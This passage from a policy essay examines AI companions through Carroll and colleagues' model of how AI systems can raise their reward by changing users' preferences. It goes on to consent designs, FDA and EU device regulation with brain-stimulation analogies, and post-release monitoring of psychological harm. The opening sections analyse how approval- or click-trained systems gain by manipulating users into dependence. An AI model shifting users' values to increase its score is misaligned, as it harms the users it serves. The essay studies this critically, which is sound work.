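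Let r(a, θ) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a, where θ covers anything that affects her evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This notation leaves out the state of the outside world, which the full model also tracks. Each action aₜ changes what happens at step t and may also change θ for the next step, so engineers who want to add up the scores have to choose which θ to use.

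Suppose a user has ten free evenings. At first she values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with her AI companion at 4. If the companion doesn't influence her, she sees friends every night, for a total of 10 × 10 = 100. Now suppose she spends the first evening with the companion, which changes her values to 3 for friends and 12 for the companion. She then spends the other nine with it too.

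| Which values score the evenings? | No influence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Those held on each evening, r(aₜ, θₜ) | 100 | 4 + (9 × 12) = 112 |
| Her initial values, r(aₜ, θ₀) | 100 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Her final values, r(aₜ, θ₁₀) | 100 | 10 × 12 = 120 |

The evenings with the companion are the same in every row. The influence lowers her score by 60 points under her initial values but raises it by 20 under her final values. Her influenced self would give the life she might have had with her friends only 30. No course of action is best under both sets of values, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

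Engineers who train an AI system choose a scorer, whether they mean to or not. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time resemble the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the last row, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues describe both correspondences as rough. A system trained either way can earn a higher score by changing the user.

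A shorter planning period sometimes removes the incentive to influence the user. Over a single evening, influence scores 4 and friends score 10. If each evening is scored by the values the user holds at the time, the totals are equal after four evenings, at 40 each, and influence has the higher total from the fifth. A system that planned only three evenings ahead would therefore not try to influence this user. But some influence brings immediate gains. Clickbait attracts clicks today and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that planned further ahead would be more likely to avoid it.

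Scoring everything by the initial values protects the user in the example, but it can harm users in other cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial values would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he then dislikes and keep him there.

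The initial values also go out of date. If the user's friends were about to move away, her preferences would have changed even without the AI. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider scoring by the values the person would have had without the system. A company could estimate these for a group by comparing users with similar people who had no companion. It couldn't observe them in any one user, because she has had the companion.

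The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the friends were replaced with evenings of drinking alone, and the companion with a support group, every number in the table would stay the same. The person would value drinking at 10 and the group at 4 before the first meeting, and drinking at 3 and the group at 12 after it. But most people would welcome this influence and trust the later self.

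Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that avoids choosing between the selves. Influence is acceptable only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. The companion fails because, on the user's initial values, it scores 40 and doing nothing scores 100. Even one evening with it fails, since nine evenings with friends and one with the companion would score 94. But the result depends on the alternative. If the user had no friends nearby and valued an evening alone at 1 throughout, the companion would pass, beating solitude by 40 to 10 on her initial values and by 120 to 10 on her later ones.

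This test extends endorsement by both selves to every self the user might become, and it is similarly strict. The support group would fail it too. When a person's possible values conflict enough, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the scorer and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### What consent to an AI companion could be

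A company could still take these problems seriously when it asks for consent, starting with specific warnings. Telling users that they are talking to a machine, as some laws require, doesn't tell them what months of conversation may do. A more useful warning would estimate a particular risk, as the 4% figure for hypomania does. Before a user turned on long-term memory or chose a romantic persona, an AI companion could show her an estimate of how many users become dependent, like the one by Kirk and colleagues but taken from trials of the actual product. It could then ask her to explain the risk in her own words, which would test her understanding better than a tick box does.

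If a model manipulated only a small minority of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, even an accurate warning based on the average across all users would give them almost no idea of what to expect. A company also cannot warn people about an effect it has never looked for.

Limits set in advance would help with unforeseen effects. When signing up, a user could cap her daily time, rule out romantic conversation or tell the companion not to discourage her from seeing friends. These limits would work like the range within which a DBS patient can adjust the amplitude. It is less clear what should happen if she later wants to remove them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

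A delay is a decent compromise between always obeying the later Alice, which would make her earlier instruction worthless, and never obeying her, which could bind her for years to a passing resolution. The assistant could tighten a limit as soon as she asked but wait two or three days before loosening one, so that she had to want the change for longer than one evening. She would set the length of the delay herself at the start. The delay would mainly protect her from impulses and from pressure within a single conversation. It wouldn't stop a slow change of values, since someone who has become attached over six months will still be attached a few days later.

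Renewed consent would extend the Dutch doctors' rule about adjustments to cover software. A company would ask again before a major change, such as a new model, a noticeably warmer persona or a larger memory. It shouldn't ask about every update, because people stop reading notices that arrive each week. A sensible threshold would depend on measured effects. If tests showed that the new version made users more attached or more certain of their opinions, the company would have to tell them and ask for consent again. Users would also need a real way to decline, such as keeping the earlier version for a while, because someone who would otherwise lose a companion she loves isn't in a good position to refuse.

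Check-ins would give the later self a chance to object, but the companion shouldn't conduct them. A user who has grown fond of a character may not want to tell it that she regrets meeting it, and training on approval could teach the model to ask in a way that gets a pleasant answer. A separate service could instead send her the list of things she said she valued at the start and ask how each is going. She could choose to have a friend answer too, as in Hurley's exercise. The service could also suggest a week without the app before she answers. A week off wouldn't restore her old values the way turning off a stimulator restored the Dutch patient's judgment, but it might remind her what her evenings were like before she used the app.

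#### Whether such consent would mean anything

Consent could become just another box to click. Most people accept terms of service without reading them, and a company can make the button large and the warning dull. Deep brain stimulation patients meet a surgeon, ask questions and sometimes go through a capacity test or a tribunal hearing, and some still misunderstand what they have agreed to. A company can't give a billion app users that much attention. The users in most danger may also be the least able to consent, since mania and psychosis undermine capacity and no clinician is there to notice. Young children can't give valid consent.

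The objection rules out using one click to excuse whatever follows. It is weaker against limits and delays, which keep working after the user has forgotten about them. The burden could also be proportionate to the stakes. Someone who wants a recipe needs no consent process, while someone setting up a romantic companion with permanent memory could reasonably spend five minutes on one. Even good consent should have a narrow effect. A user's agreement to be influenced shouldn't excuse a company that trains its model to exploit her, just as a patient's signature doesn't excuse a surgeon who operates badly.

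Another objection is that ordinary life changes people's preferences and nobody asks for their consent. New friends change people, and so does having a child, which parents agree to without knowing how it will change them. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that almost everyone has to revise their sense of who they are at some point, such as after a divorce or the death of a partner. They think the relevant question about deep brain stimulation is whether patients experience such a change as disruptive or liberating.

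Events such as divorce also change people, which is a good reason not to treat every change of taste as an injury. Someone shouldn't have to sign a consent form before a chatbot introduces her to opera. The case for asking for consent is that a company can test how its AI companion changes people, profit from the change and alter the companion to produce more of it. Nobody does this with divorce. A friend may also want more of someone's time, but his own time is limited and other people can see what he is doing.

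A rule against any change to users would be worse than no rule. People go to tutors and therapists to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Consent is easiest to defend in these cases because the user can say how she hopes to change. A man who asks a chatbot to help him overcome his fear of parties has stated a goal, and he can check a few months later whether he is going to parties.

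## Approval before sale and the test of intended use

A patient can weigh a 4% risk of hypomania before surgery only because researchers measured it. Implant makers pay for much of that research because the law keeps their products off the market until an outside body has seen the evidence. A company that sells an AI companion faces no such requirement. The difference comes more from how the law defines a medical device than from how risky the two products are.

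### How US law recognises a device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a machine, implant or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. So is an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", unless it works mainly by chemical action, which would make it a drug. A brain stimulator for healthy people who want to concentrate better can therefore be a device even if its maker never mentions an illness.

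Officials infer a product's intended use from the maker's labels, advertisements and sales talk, and FDA regulations let them consider its design too. In practice, the maker's claims matter most. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to the National Law Review, the agency pointed to the company's descriptions of daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights.

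Once a product counts as a device, the FDA places it in one of three classes. Class I is for low-risk products, such as bandages, and most Class I products need no review before sale. Class II is for moderate-risk products, and Class III is for the highest-risk ones, including most implanted brain stimulators. The class largely determines which route to market the maker must take.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
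|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials |
| De novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The same assurance, with help from controls that the FDA writes for the new category |
| Clearance, known as 510(k) | Mostly class II | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
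| Humanitarian device exemption | Devices for conditions affecting at most 8,000 Americans a year | Safety, and a probable benefit that outweighs the risk |

More than 96% of AI-enabled medical devices are cleared by similarity to an older device, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported by 24x7. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker may not need to run a clinical trial.

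De novo decisions affect more than the device in question, because later makers can use the first device as their comparison. In 2020 the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, by this route. Some newer psychiatric apps rely on the category it created, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker published by a company with its own mental health app. If the FDA ever authorises a first chatbot for depression in this way, its competitors will be held to whatever standard of evidence it met.

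### Europe's exception for brain stimulators

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose, and it sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. But an annex lists products that must follow the device rules even if they have no medical purpose. One entry covers equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to alter brain activity, such as a headset sold to video game players. In 2022 the European Commission put these non-medical stimulators in class III, the same class as implanted stimulators.

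Many scientists thought this was excessive. In 2024 Andrea Antal and other researchers objected that the Commission had overstated the dangers of stimulation through the scalp and was threatening their research. They may well be right about the class. Still, the annex shows that lawmakers can base a review requirement on what a product does to the brain, whatever its maker says it is for. The annex does not cover chatbots, because they do not send energy through the skull.

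### Twenty-six patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder

In February 2009 the FDA granted Medtronic a humanitarian exemption for deep brain stimulation in severe OCD. The evidence came from 26 patients at four centres, whose symptoms fell by an average of 40% over a year, but there was no control group. At the time, such exemptions were limited to conditions affecting fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. OCD affects roughly one adult in a hundred, so the device qualified only because the FDA counted just the patients whose severe illness had not responded to other treatments.

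In *Misuse of the FDA's Humanitarian Device Exemption in Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2011), Fins, Mayberg and colleagues argued that the exemption had removed the need for a trial large enough to give a reliable answer. They said this put patients at risk, held back research and gave the manufacturer a marketing opportunity. They asked Congress and regulators to stop companies from using the exemption to avoid careful research.

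The exemption had a reasonable purpose. These patients had often been ill for decades, and the surgical alternative permanently destroyed brain tissue. Local ethics committees also had to approve the device's use. And the treatment may well work. In a Dutch trial of 16 patients that Denys and colleagues published in 2010, symptom scores were about 25% lower with the current on than with it off, when neither the patients nor their assessors knew which was which. But the trial was small, and it shows that a controlled comparison was possible. The critics' strongest point is that once patients can get a treatment outside a trial, fewer of them will accept a one-in-two chance of a dummy version. The same problem applies to AI companions, which have been available outside trials for years.

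### Stimulation for depression

Brain stimulation for depression is an example of what happens when a maker does have to run the trial. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported that stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in sadness, had brought lasting improvement to four of six patients whom nothing else had helped. In a 2008 study of 20 patients, 60% had responded after six months, but everyone in both studies knew that the stimulator was on.

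The manufacturer St. Jude Medical then paid for a large controlled trial called BROADEN. Surgeons implanted the device in 90 patients between 2008 and 2012, and the company stopped recruiting after an interim analysis suggested that the trial would probably fail. For six months, 60 patients received stimulation and 30 had the current off, and none of them knew which group they were in. Holtzheimer and colleagues published the results in 2017. Twelve patients (20%) responded with stimulation and five (17%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Twenty-eight patients had serious adverse events, which in seven patients were related to the device or the surgery.

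In an open study, researchers would have credited the implant with those 17%. Patients can improve because an operation gives them hope. People also tend to enter a trial when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Mayberg had signed the 2011 article in which researchers asked for better trials.

BROADEN also shows how a trial can mislead in the other direction. All the patients later received stimulation, and about half were responding after two years. That could mean the treatment works slowly and six months was too short. The improvement could also have come from two years of adjustments, other treatments and luck. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right, because the trial no longer had a control group by then.

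Full approval also doesn't prove that a device worked better than a sham treatment. The FDA approved vagus nerve stimulation for resistant depression in 2005, although in the main controlled trial 15% of patients had responded after ten weeks with the current on and 10% with it off. A Senate committee report later found that a senior official had overruled the agency's scientific reviewers. The treatment is still available, as is magnetic stimulation through the scalp, which the FDA first allowed for depression in 2008. In December 2025, the agency approved an electrical headset made by Flow Neuroscience for use at home. DBS for depression remains experimental in 2026, more than twenty years after the first six patients were treated.

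An AI company with millions of satisfied users has the same kind of evidence as those first open studies. Its users chose the product, know they are using it, and mostly leave if they do not like it.

### The same model under two labels

Suppose a company builds two apps on one language model, with the same memory and the same gentle persona. It advertises the first as a friend who is always there and the second as a treatment for major depression. The second is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. The first can be sold without it, even though lonely, depressed people will probably be among its keenest users.

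The wellness policy makes the gap wider. In 2016, Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against other low-risk wellness products, a policy it reissued in *General Wellness* (2026). Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) explains that a claim to promote relaxation or manage stress counts as wellness, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes a middle category, in which a maker may say that its product helps people live well with anxiety as long as it doesn't promise a measurable clinical result.

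To count as low risk under this policy, a product must be non-invasive and not implanted, among other requirements. These tests make sense for a wristband but are almost no help in assessing an AI companion, because its risks don't come from breaking the skin.

The intended-use test also gives companies a reason not to study how their products affect users. A company that runs a careful trial, finds that its chatbot relieves depression and advertises the result becomes a device manufacturer, while a competitor that never tests for such effects and promises only friendship does not.

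### What the FDA's advisers wanted from a therapy chatbot

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its chair began by excluding broadly available chatbots, so the meeting covered only products with a medical purpose. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the case the agency asked the committee to consider, in which a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, and the doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, for use alone at home.

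According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's members liked the prospect of earlier and wider access to treatment, particularly in rural areas, but worried about bad advice, missed signs of self-harm, overuse and dependence. Before sale, they wanted trials that enrolled the kinds of patients who would use the product and measured everyday functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot failed to spot a crisis. They said clinicians should supervise its first tests, and evaluators could relax that supervision in steps.

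They also asked for better comparisons than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the comparison measures the effect of hope along with that of the treatment, which is the mistake that BROADEN exposed. The best-known evidence in the field comes from a randomised trial that used a waiting list as its control group. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that in this trial Therabot, a chatbot his team trained on conversations written by experts, had reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.

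The label would have to state that the therapist is an AI, what the product is for, who may prescribe it, what happens to the data and how the maker showed that the product works. It would also carry crisis contacts and a warning about excessive use. Some members doubted how much such reminders achieve. One, Tom Maddox, argued that regulators might have to limit what these systems do.

The FDA then asked the committee about other versions of the chatbot. The first would be sold without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression. The committee would consider this only for mild illness, with proof that the chatbot worked as well as it did under supervision. The next versions would also diagnose people or treat anyone who felt sad. Members saw much greater risk at each step, and more again for children. Companion apps already offer something close to the last version, a chatbot that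 talks to anyone who feels sad, with no doctor involved.

Sneha Dave, whose organisation Generation Patient represents young people with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because people already use them for mental health support. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the line between wellness and treatment flawed, since a vulnerable person can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, speaking for Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said that people turn to AI because they can't get care, and that existing policy already deals with the main risks of low-risk products. Hull is right that care is in short supply, but the shortage is a reason to find out which chatbots help.

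At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and none used generative AI for a mental health condition. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, and Moen found that it still contained no such device. The closest is Motivista, a prescription app for adults with schizophrenia that the agency cleared in July 2026, but it isn't a conversational AI. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the app is used alongside ordinary outpatient care to treat the loss of motivation and expression that often comes with the illness.

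### The discussion paper of August 2026

Nine months later, the FDA published a broader paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions, makes no commitments, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

The paper would judge risk by what the software does and by the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four things the software might do: give information, direct the user to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. A suggestion of hydrocortisone for poison ivy scores low on both measures. Software that only gives advice can still score high, for example when it advises on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit.

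The FDA would look at substance, so an instruction would still count as an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. It would also consider whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

The paper models testing before sale on how medicine examines doctors, since a chatbot can't be tested on every possible conversation, just as a medical student isn't tested on every patient she might meet. The maker would first run the finished product through standard tests in up to ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty and communicating without coercive language (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).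 The maker would then confirm the product's performance in clinical conditions. The least demanding method uses records of past patients. Another runs the device alongside normal care while hiding its answers from staff, and the most demanding is a prospective trial.

Most device makers would build on another company's model and may know little about it. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary foundation model files. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its architecture, training data and known failures, and device makers could refer to the file with permission. Having a file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose so much, and asks what would make the files useful.

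The FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*), including some from patients, care providers and manufacturers (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Business wants the axes to guide evidence without becoming a new set of classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. It also objects to the word "competency", which suggests human-like ability, and asks the agency not to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it directly. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, most welcomes accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

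Companions are largely missing from this discussion. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify which functions count as devices. Even if companions did count, the second axis would fit them badly. It measures the harm from relying on an incorrect output, but a user can become dependent on a companion that never tells her anything false, without any single reply looking dangerous to a reviewer.

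### The case for approving AI before release

Some researchers would require approval for AI well beyond medicine. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared foundation models to the medical devices that the FDA classes as riskiest. It proposed requiring developers to prove to a regulator that their models are safe at set points, including before release, and giving outside evaluators access to the models. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute in the US, is more doubtful about copying the whole FDA system. But it supports the power to keep a product off the market, because this makes companies produce information that nobody else could, including much of what doctors know about drugs.

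The best argument for requiring approval before AI companions are sold is that only the company can assign its real users to different versions of its product. Requiring it to do so before release would produce the missing evidence, even if the regulator then approved nearly everything.

One objection is that a general chatbot has no single use to approve, since the same product writes emails and comforts people. For devices, the FDA evaluates the finished product in its intended use rather than the underlying model by itself. That approach would work for a dedicated companion app, but it works less well for a general assistant that some users treat as a friend.

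There is also no agreed measure of success for friendship like the symptom scales used for depression. A regulator could skip effectiveness and test only for harm, such as growing dependence or loneliness. That would be simpler, but the FDA accepts the risks of brain surgery because it can weigh them against a benefit. Without a measure of benefit, officials would have to decide how much dependence is acceptable in return for pleasure, a question societies have never settled for alcohol or gambling.

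Trials of AI companions can be much quicker than device trials, where delay is a fair complaint. BROADEN, a brain implant trial, took more than four years to enrol 90 people, and few chatbot models stay on sale that long. Kirk and colleagues found in only four weeks that warm models made a dependence-like pattern more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a similar rise, say from 21% to 25% of users, a company would need about 1,700 people in each of two groups, and a large company could recruit them in a day.

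Detecting rare harms requires much larger trials. If a new version doubled the rate of some serious delusion from one user in 10,000 to two, the same calculation gives about 235,000 people in each group. Enrolling that many people would practically amount to releasing the product. Approval before sale can therefore catch common effects, such as attachment, but will miss most rare ones.

Lost benefits are harder to dismiss, because nobody records them. If a chatbot would have helped someone through a bad winter but was still under review, no one will file an adverse event report. Jacobson warned the committee against rigid rules that allow AI therapy only by prescription or for one diagnosis, when so many people can't find a therapist. The FDA is trying a compromise for some digital health devices. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes the agency's TEMPO pilot, which lets selected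 makers offer these devices in routine care before authorisation while they collect data. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. People may lose less than it seems by waiting for AI companions, since the warm models that Kirk and colleagues tested brought no lasting emotional benefit.

Approval can also protect companies rather than users. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that companies might use an FDA authorisation as a defence when injured users sue. Small developers complained about cost at the same meeting, and users would have less choice if only the largest companies could afford to meet a requirement.

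### A trigger based on foreseeable effects

Requiring approval before sale doesn't help if a company can avoid review by calling its product a friend. Lawmakers could instead require review whenever a maker can foresee that its product will change users' minds in lasting ways, however it advertises the product.

The FDA made a similar attempt in 1996, when it claimed authority over cigarettes. It argued that manufacturers knew nicotine would alter the body and designed their products accordingly, although they advertised only pleasure. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress had dealt with tobacco separately and had never meant the FDA to regulate it under this law. It did not decide whether foreseeable effects can establish intended use. Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in a new statute in 2009. An attempt to stretch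 the device definition to cover AI companions would probably meet the same resistance, so a new law seems safer.

The bigger difficulty is that "foreseeable effects" covers too much. Novels, football clubs and churches foreseeably change what people believe and whom they love, and few people want a regulator to approve them, so the term would need a narrower meaning. Europe's list of brain stimulators suggests one method: naming the features that bring a product under regulation. For AI companions, these might be long-term memory about the user, a persona that expresses affection, and training that rewards approval or time spent. Developers could check such a list before building anything, but they could also drop one feature to avoid regulation, much as they now avoid it by not using the word "treatment".

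A rule based on measured effects is harder to evade than one based on listed features, but a company that fears the results won't volunteer to measure them. The two methods would work better in sequence. A company whose product had the listed features and many users would first have to run a short randomised trial, using measures it didn't choose. Only a product that clearly increased dependence or false beliefs would go to a regulator for full review. A recipe assistant with a good memory would pass the trial in a few weeks. A companion might too, if its makers had designed it so that people could stop using it.

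## Monitoring for psychological harm after release

Short trials miss most rare harms, so someone has to look for them after release. Implant regulators usually approve a stimulator on evidence from a few hundred patients or fewer, then rely on doctors, patients and the manufacturer to report problems. This system detects broken hardware fairly well but often misses changes in mood. It would therefore probably work poorly for AI companions, which have no hardware to fail and whose harms are mainly psychological.

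### How regulators hear about a faulty stimulator

The basic document in the United States is the medical device report. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, it describes an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals that use the devices must file these reports, while doctors and patients may choose to. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to file after learning of the incident. The FDA publishes the reports, without names, in its MAUDE database, which goes back to 1993.

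MAUDE only contains reports about people who had a problem. To work out how often problems occur, a regulator also needs to know how many people have the device and are doing well. The FDA can require a manufacturer to collect this information in a follow-up study, either as a condition of approval or by a later order. Manufacturers and hospitals also keep registries, which enrol patients at surgery and record their outcomes, good or bad, over the following years.

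Companies usually recall faulty devices voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall. A recalled implant often stays in the patient. The company may send a letter to the doctor, who then examines the patient, or it may change the software. A company must get the FDA's approval, through a supplement to the original application, before changing a high-risk device in a way that affects its safety or effectiveness.

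In the EU, the maker of a class III device, such as an implanted brain stimulator, must also write a safety report at least once a year, which a notified body evaluates. In the report, the maker summarises complaints and follow-up studies and states whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device, so regulators can compare the number of injuries with the number of users.

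### Eighty thousand reports about spinal stimulators

Hospitals have long underreported problems with medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. Nobody has a good estimate of what share is reported now.

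The best-known investigation of the modern system is the Implant Files, a 2018 project by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than 50 media partners. The Associated Press examined spinal cord stimulators, which send current through wires along the spine to block pain. Some of the companies that make them also make brain stimulators. According to *Spinal Cord Stimulators a Leading Cause of Device-Related Injury* (Goodman, 2018), the FDA received 78,172 reports of injuries related to spinal cord stimulators between 2008 and 2017. Only hip prostheses and insulin pumps had more reports.

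It is hard to say how bad this is. The AP's story, published by MPR News as *Spinal-cord stimulators help some patients, injure others* (2018), puts the number of implants at about 60,000 a year. If surgeons had implanted that many in each of the ten years, there would have been roughly 13 injury reports for every 100 implants. But a patient can generate several reports or none, and the FDA does not publish the number of implants. The manufacturer Boston Scientific said that more than 95% of the injuries reported for its devices were temporary or reversible. The database also held over 500 reports of deaths, most with too little detail to tell whether the stimulator caused the death.

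The AP's account of one patient shows how a device problem can go unreported. Valerie McJunkin, who had a nerve disorder in her legs, began to get random shocks within days of her operation. She said that her doctor and a sales representative from the manufacturer, Abbott, suggested it was her fault because "stimulators don't do that". Abbott later sent her a certified letter saying it was recalling the device because of a glitch. Most of the 40 patients the AP interviewed said that sales representatives had adjusted their stimulators, often with no doctor or nurse in the room. The first person to hear a complaint was therefore often a manufacturer's representative.

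Design review was also less strict than it sounds. The FDA had approved only six new spinal cord stimulators since 1984, but had allowed 835 changes to them, from new sterilisation methods to updated designs. Companies had recalled stimulators 50 times since 2005, and none of those recalls warned of a risk of serious injury or death. The FDA denied that its oversight had failed. Its device director said about 190,000 different devices were on the American market and very few attracted attention.

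In Australia the reports eventually led to action. In 2022 the national regulator, the TGA, responded to growing concerns about the safety and performance of spinal cord stimulators by starting a review of every model on its register. It cancelled some of them from 21 August 2024, according to Woodrow's *Patient selection critical after TGA cancels some spinal cord stimulator devices* (2024). Healthed's *Regulation of spinal cord stimulators lags behind the evidence, researcher says* reports that 12 models were removed and conditions were placed on the other 70. The Medical Republic's *Spinal cord stimulators under scrutiny* gives the figures as 30 and 52. Both pairs add up to 82, so they probably describe different stages of the review. The regulator did not recall the cancelled models, and doctors could use up remaining stock. Private Healthcare Australia's *More action needed to protect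 patients from harmful medical devices* (2024) calls for a law obliging doctors to report harm. The proposal is sensible, even though the group represents health insurers, who would save money if fewer people had these implants.

### Broken leads and changed moods

Bennett, MacGuire and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices*, searched ten years of MAUDE reports on stimulators for Parkinson's disease. They counted 221 complications, including 36 infections and 19 leads that had moved. None involved depression or suicide, and the only psychological complaints were single cases of anxiety, panic, delirium and impulsivity. The search left out the category that contains Medtronic's and Abbott's devices, so it covered mainly Boston Scientific's and may have missed other reports.

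Doctors who review patients' full records find many more psychiatric problems than MAUDE reports show. Buhmann, Huckhagel and colleagues (2017), in *Adverse events in deep brain stimulation*, examined the files of 123 consecutive patients at a Hamburg hospital, covering an average of 4.7 years, and found psychiatric adverse events in 48 of them, or 39%. They counted events whether or not stimulation had caused them, and many of these people would have become depressed or confused without an implant. But MAUDE reports are also supposed to include incidents to which a device only *may* have contributed, and the gap between 39% and almost nothing is too wide for differences in definition to fully explain.

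A broken lead shows up on an X-ray and must be a device fault, but a change of mood reaches a database only if several people pass the information on. The patient has to notice the change and mention it. The studies of impulsiveness after surgery suggest that some patients do not notice, and others notice but say nothing. D'Imperio and Ienca (2024), in *Deep brain stimulation and suicide attempts in treatment-resistant patients*, describe a 66-year-old woman who concealed her distress before attempting suicide twice.

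The doctor then has to ask about the problem and record it. Buhmann and colleagues note that doctors often do neither unless it seems severe. Even careful trials differ in how often they record psychological problems. Among those they compare, one recorded depression 33 times in 124 Parkinson's patients and another five times in 78. Doctors' views of what counts as a problem also change. More than a decade earlier, they had welcomed some patients' new initiative and independence after surgery, but the same behaviour would now make them worry about impulse control.

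Even when the doctor records the change, it is easy to attribute it to the illness. *Deep Brain Stimulation Is Effective for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, which combines several trials, reports that two patients in one trial died by suicide. The researchers judged both deaths unrelated to stimulation, because both patients had attempted suicide before and stimulation did not seem to make patients more impulsive. They may have been right, but most people who get an experimental brain implant for depression are severely ill, so a patient's history could be used to rule out the device as a cause in almost any such case.

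The law requires reports of serious injuries, roughly those that threaten life, cause permanent damage or need medical treatment to prevent such damage. If a man becomes selfish and loses his friends after getting an implant, that doesn't obviously count as a serious injury.

### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose that everyone did report honestly. Regulators would still need enough people to observe. If a harm strikes 1 user in 10,000, each user has a 0.9999 chance of escaping it, and the chance that *n* users all escape is 0.9999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an observer needs enough users to bring that figure down to 0.05:

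n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: divide 3 by the risk.

| How common the harm is | Users needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance that a trial of 200 sees one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2% |

NeuroPace's three-year study of its epilepsy stimulator included 324 people, which is large for this field, but it would have had only about a 3% chance of finding the rarest of these harms. By the same rule, a trial of 200 people that finds no cases can rule out only a risk above about 1.5%, and 1.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 18 million people.

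Seeing a case is also much easier than recognising that the product caused it. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group of 30,000 would have around four suicides a year even if nobody in it used a chatbot. One case could be enough to identify a side effect that never otherwise occurs. But depression, mania and loneliness are already common, so a product that causes more of them can only be caught by comparing rates. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 therefore takes about 235,000 people in each group, rather than 30,000.

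### A million people a week

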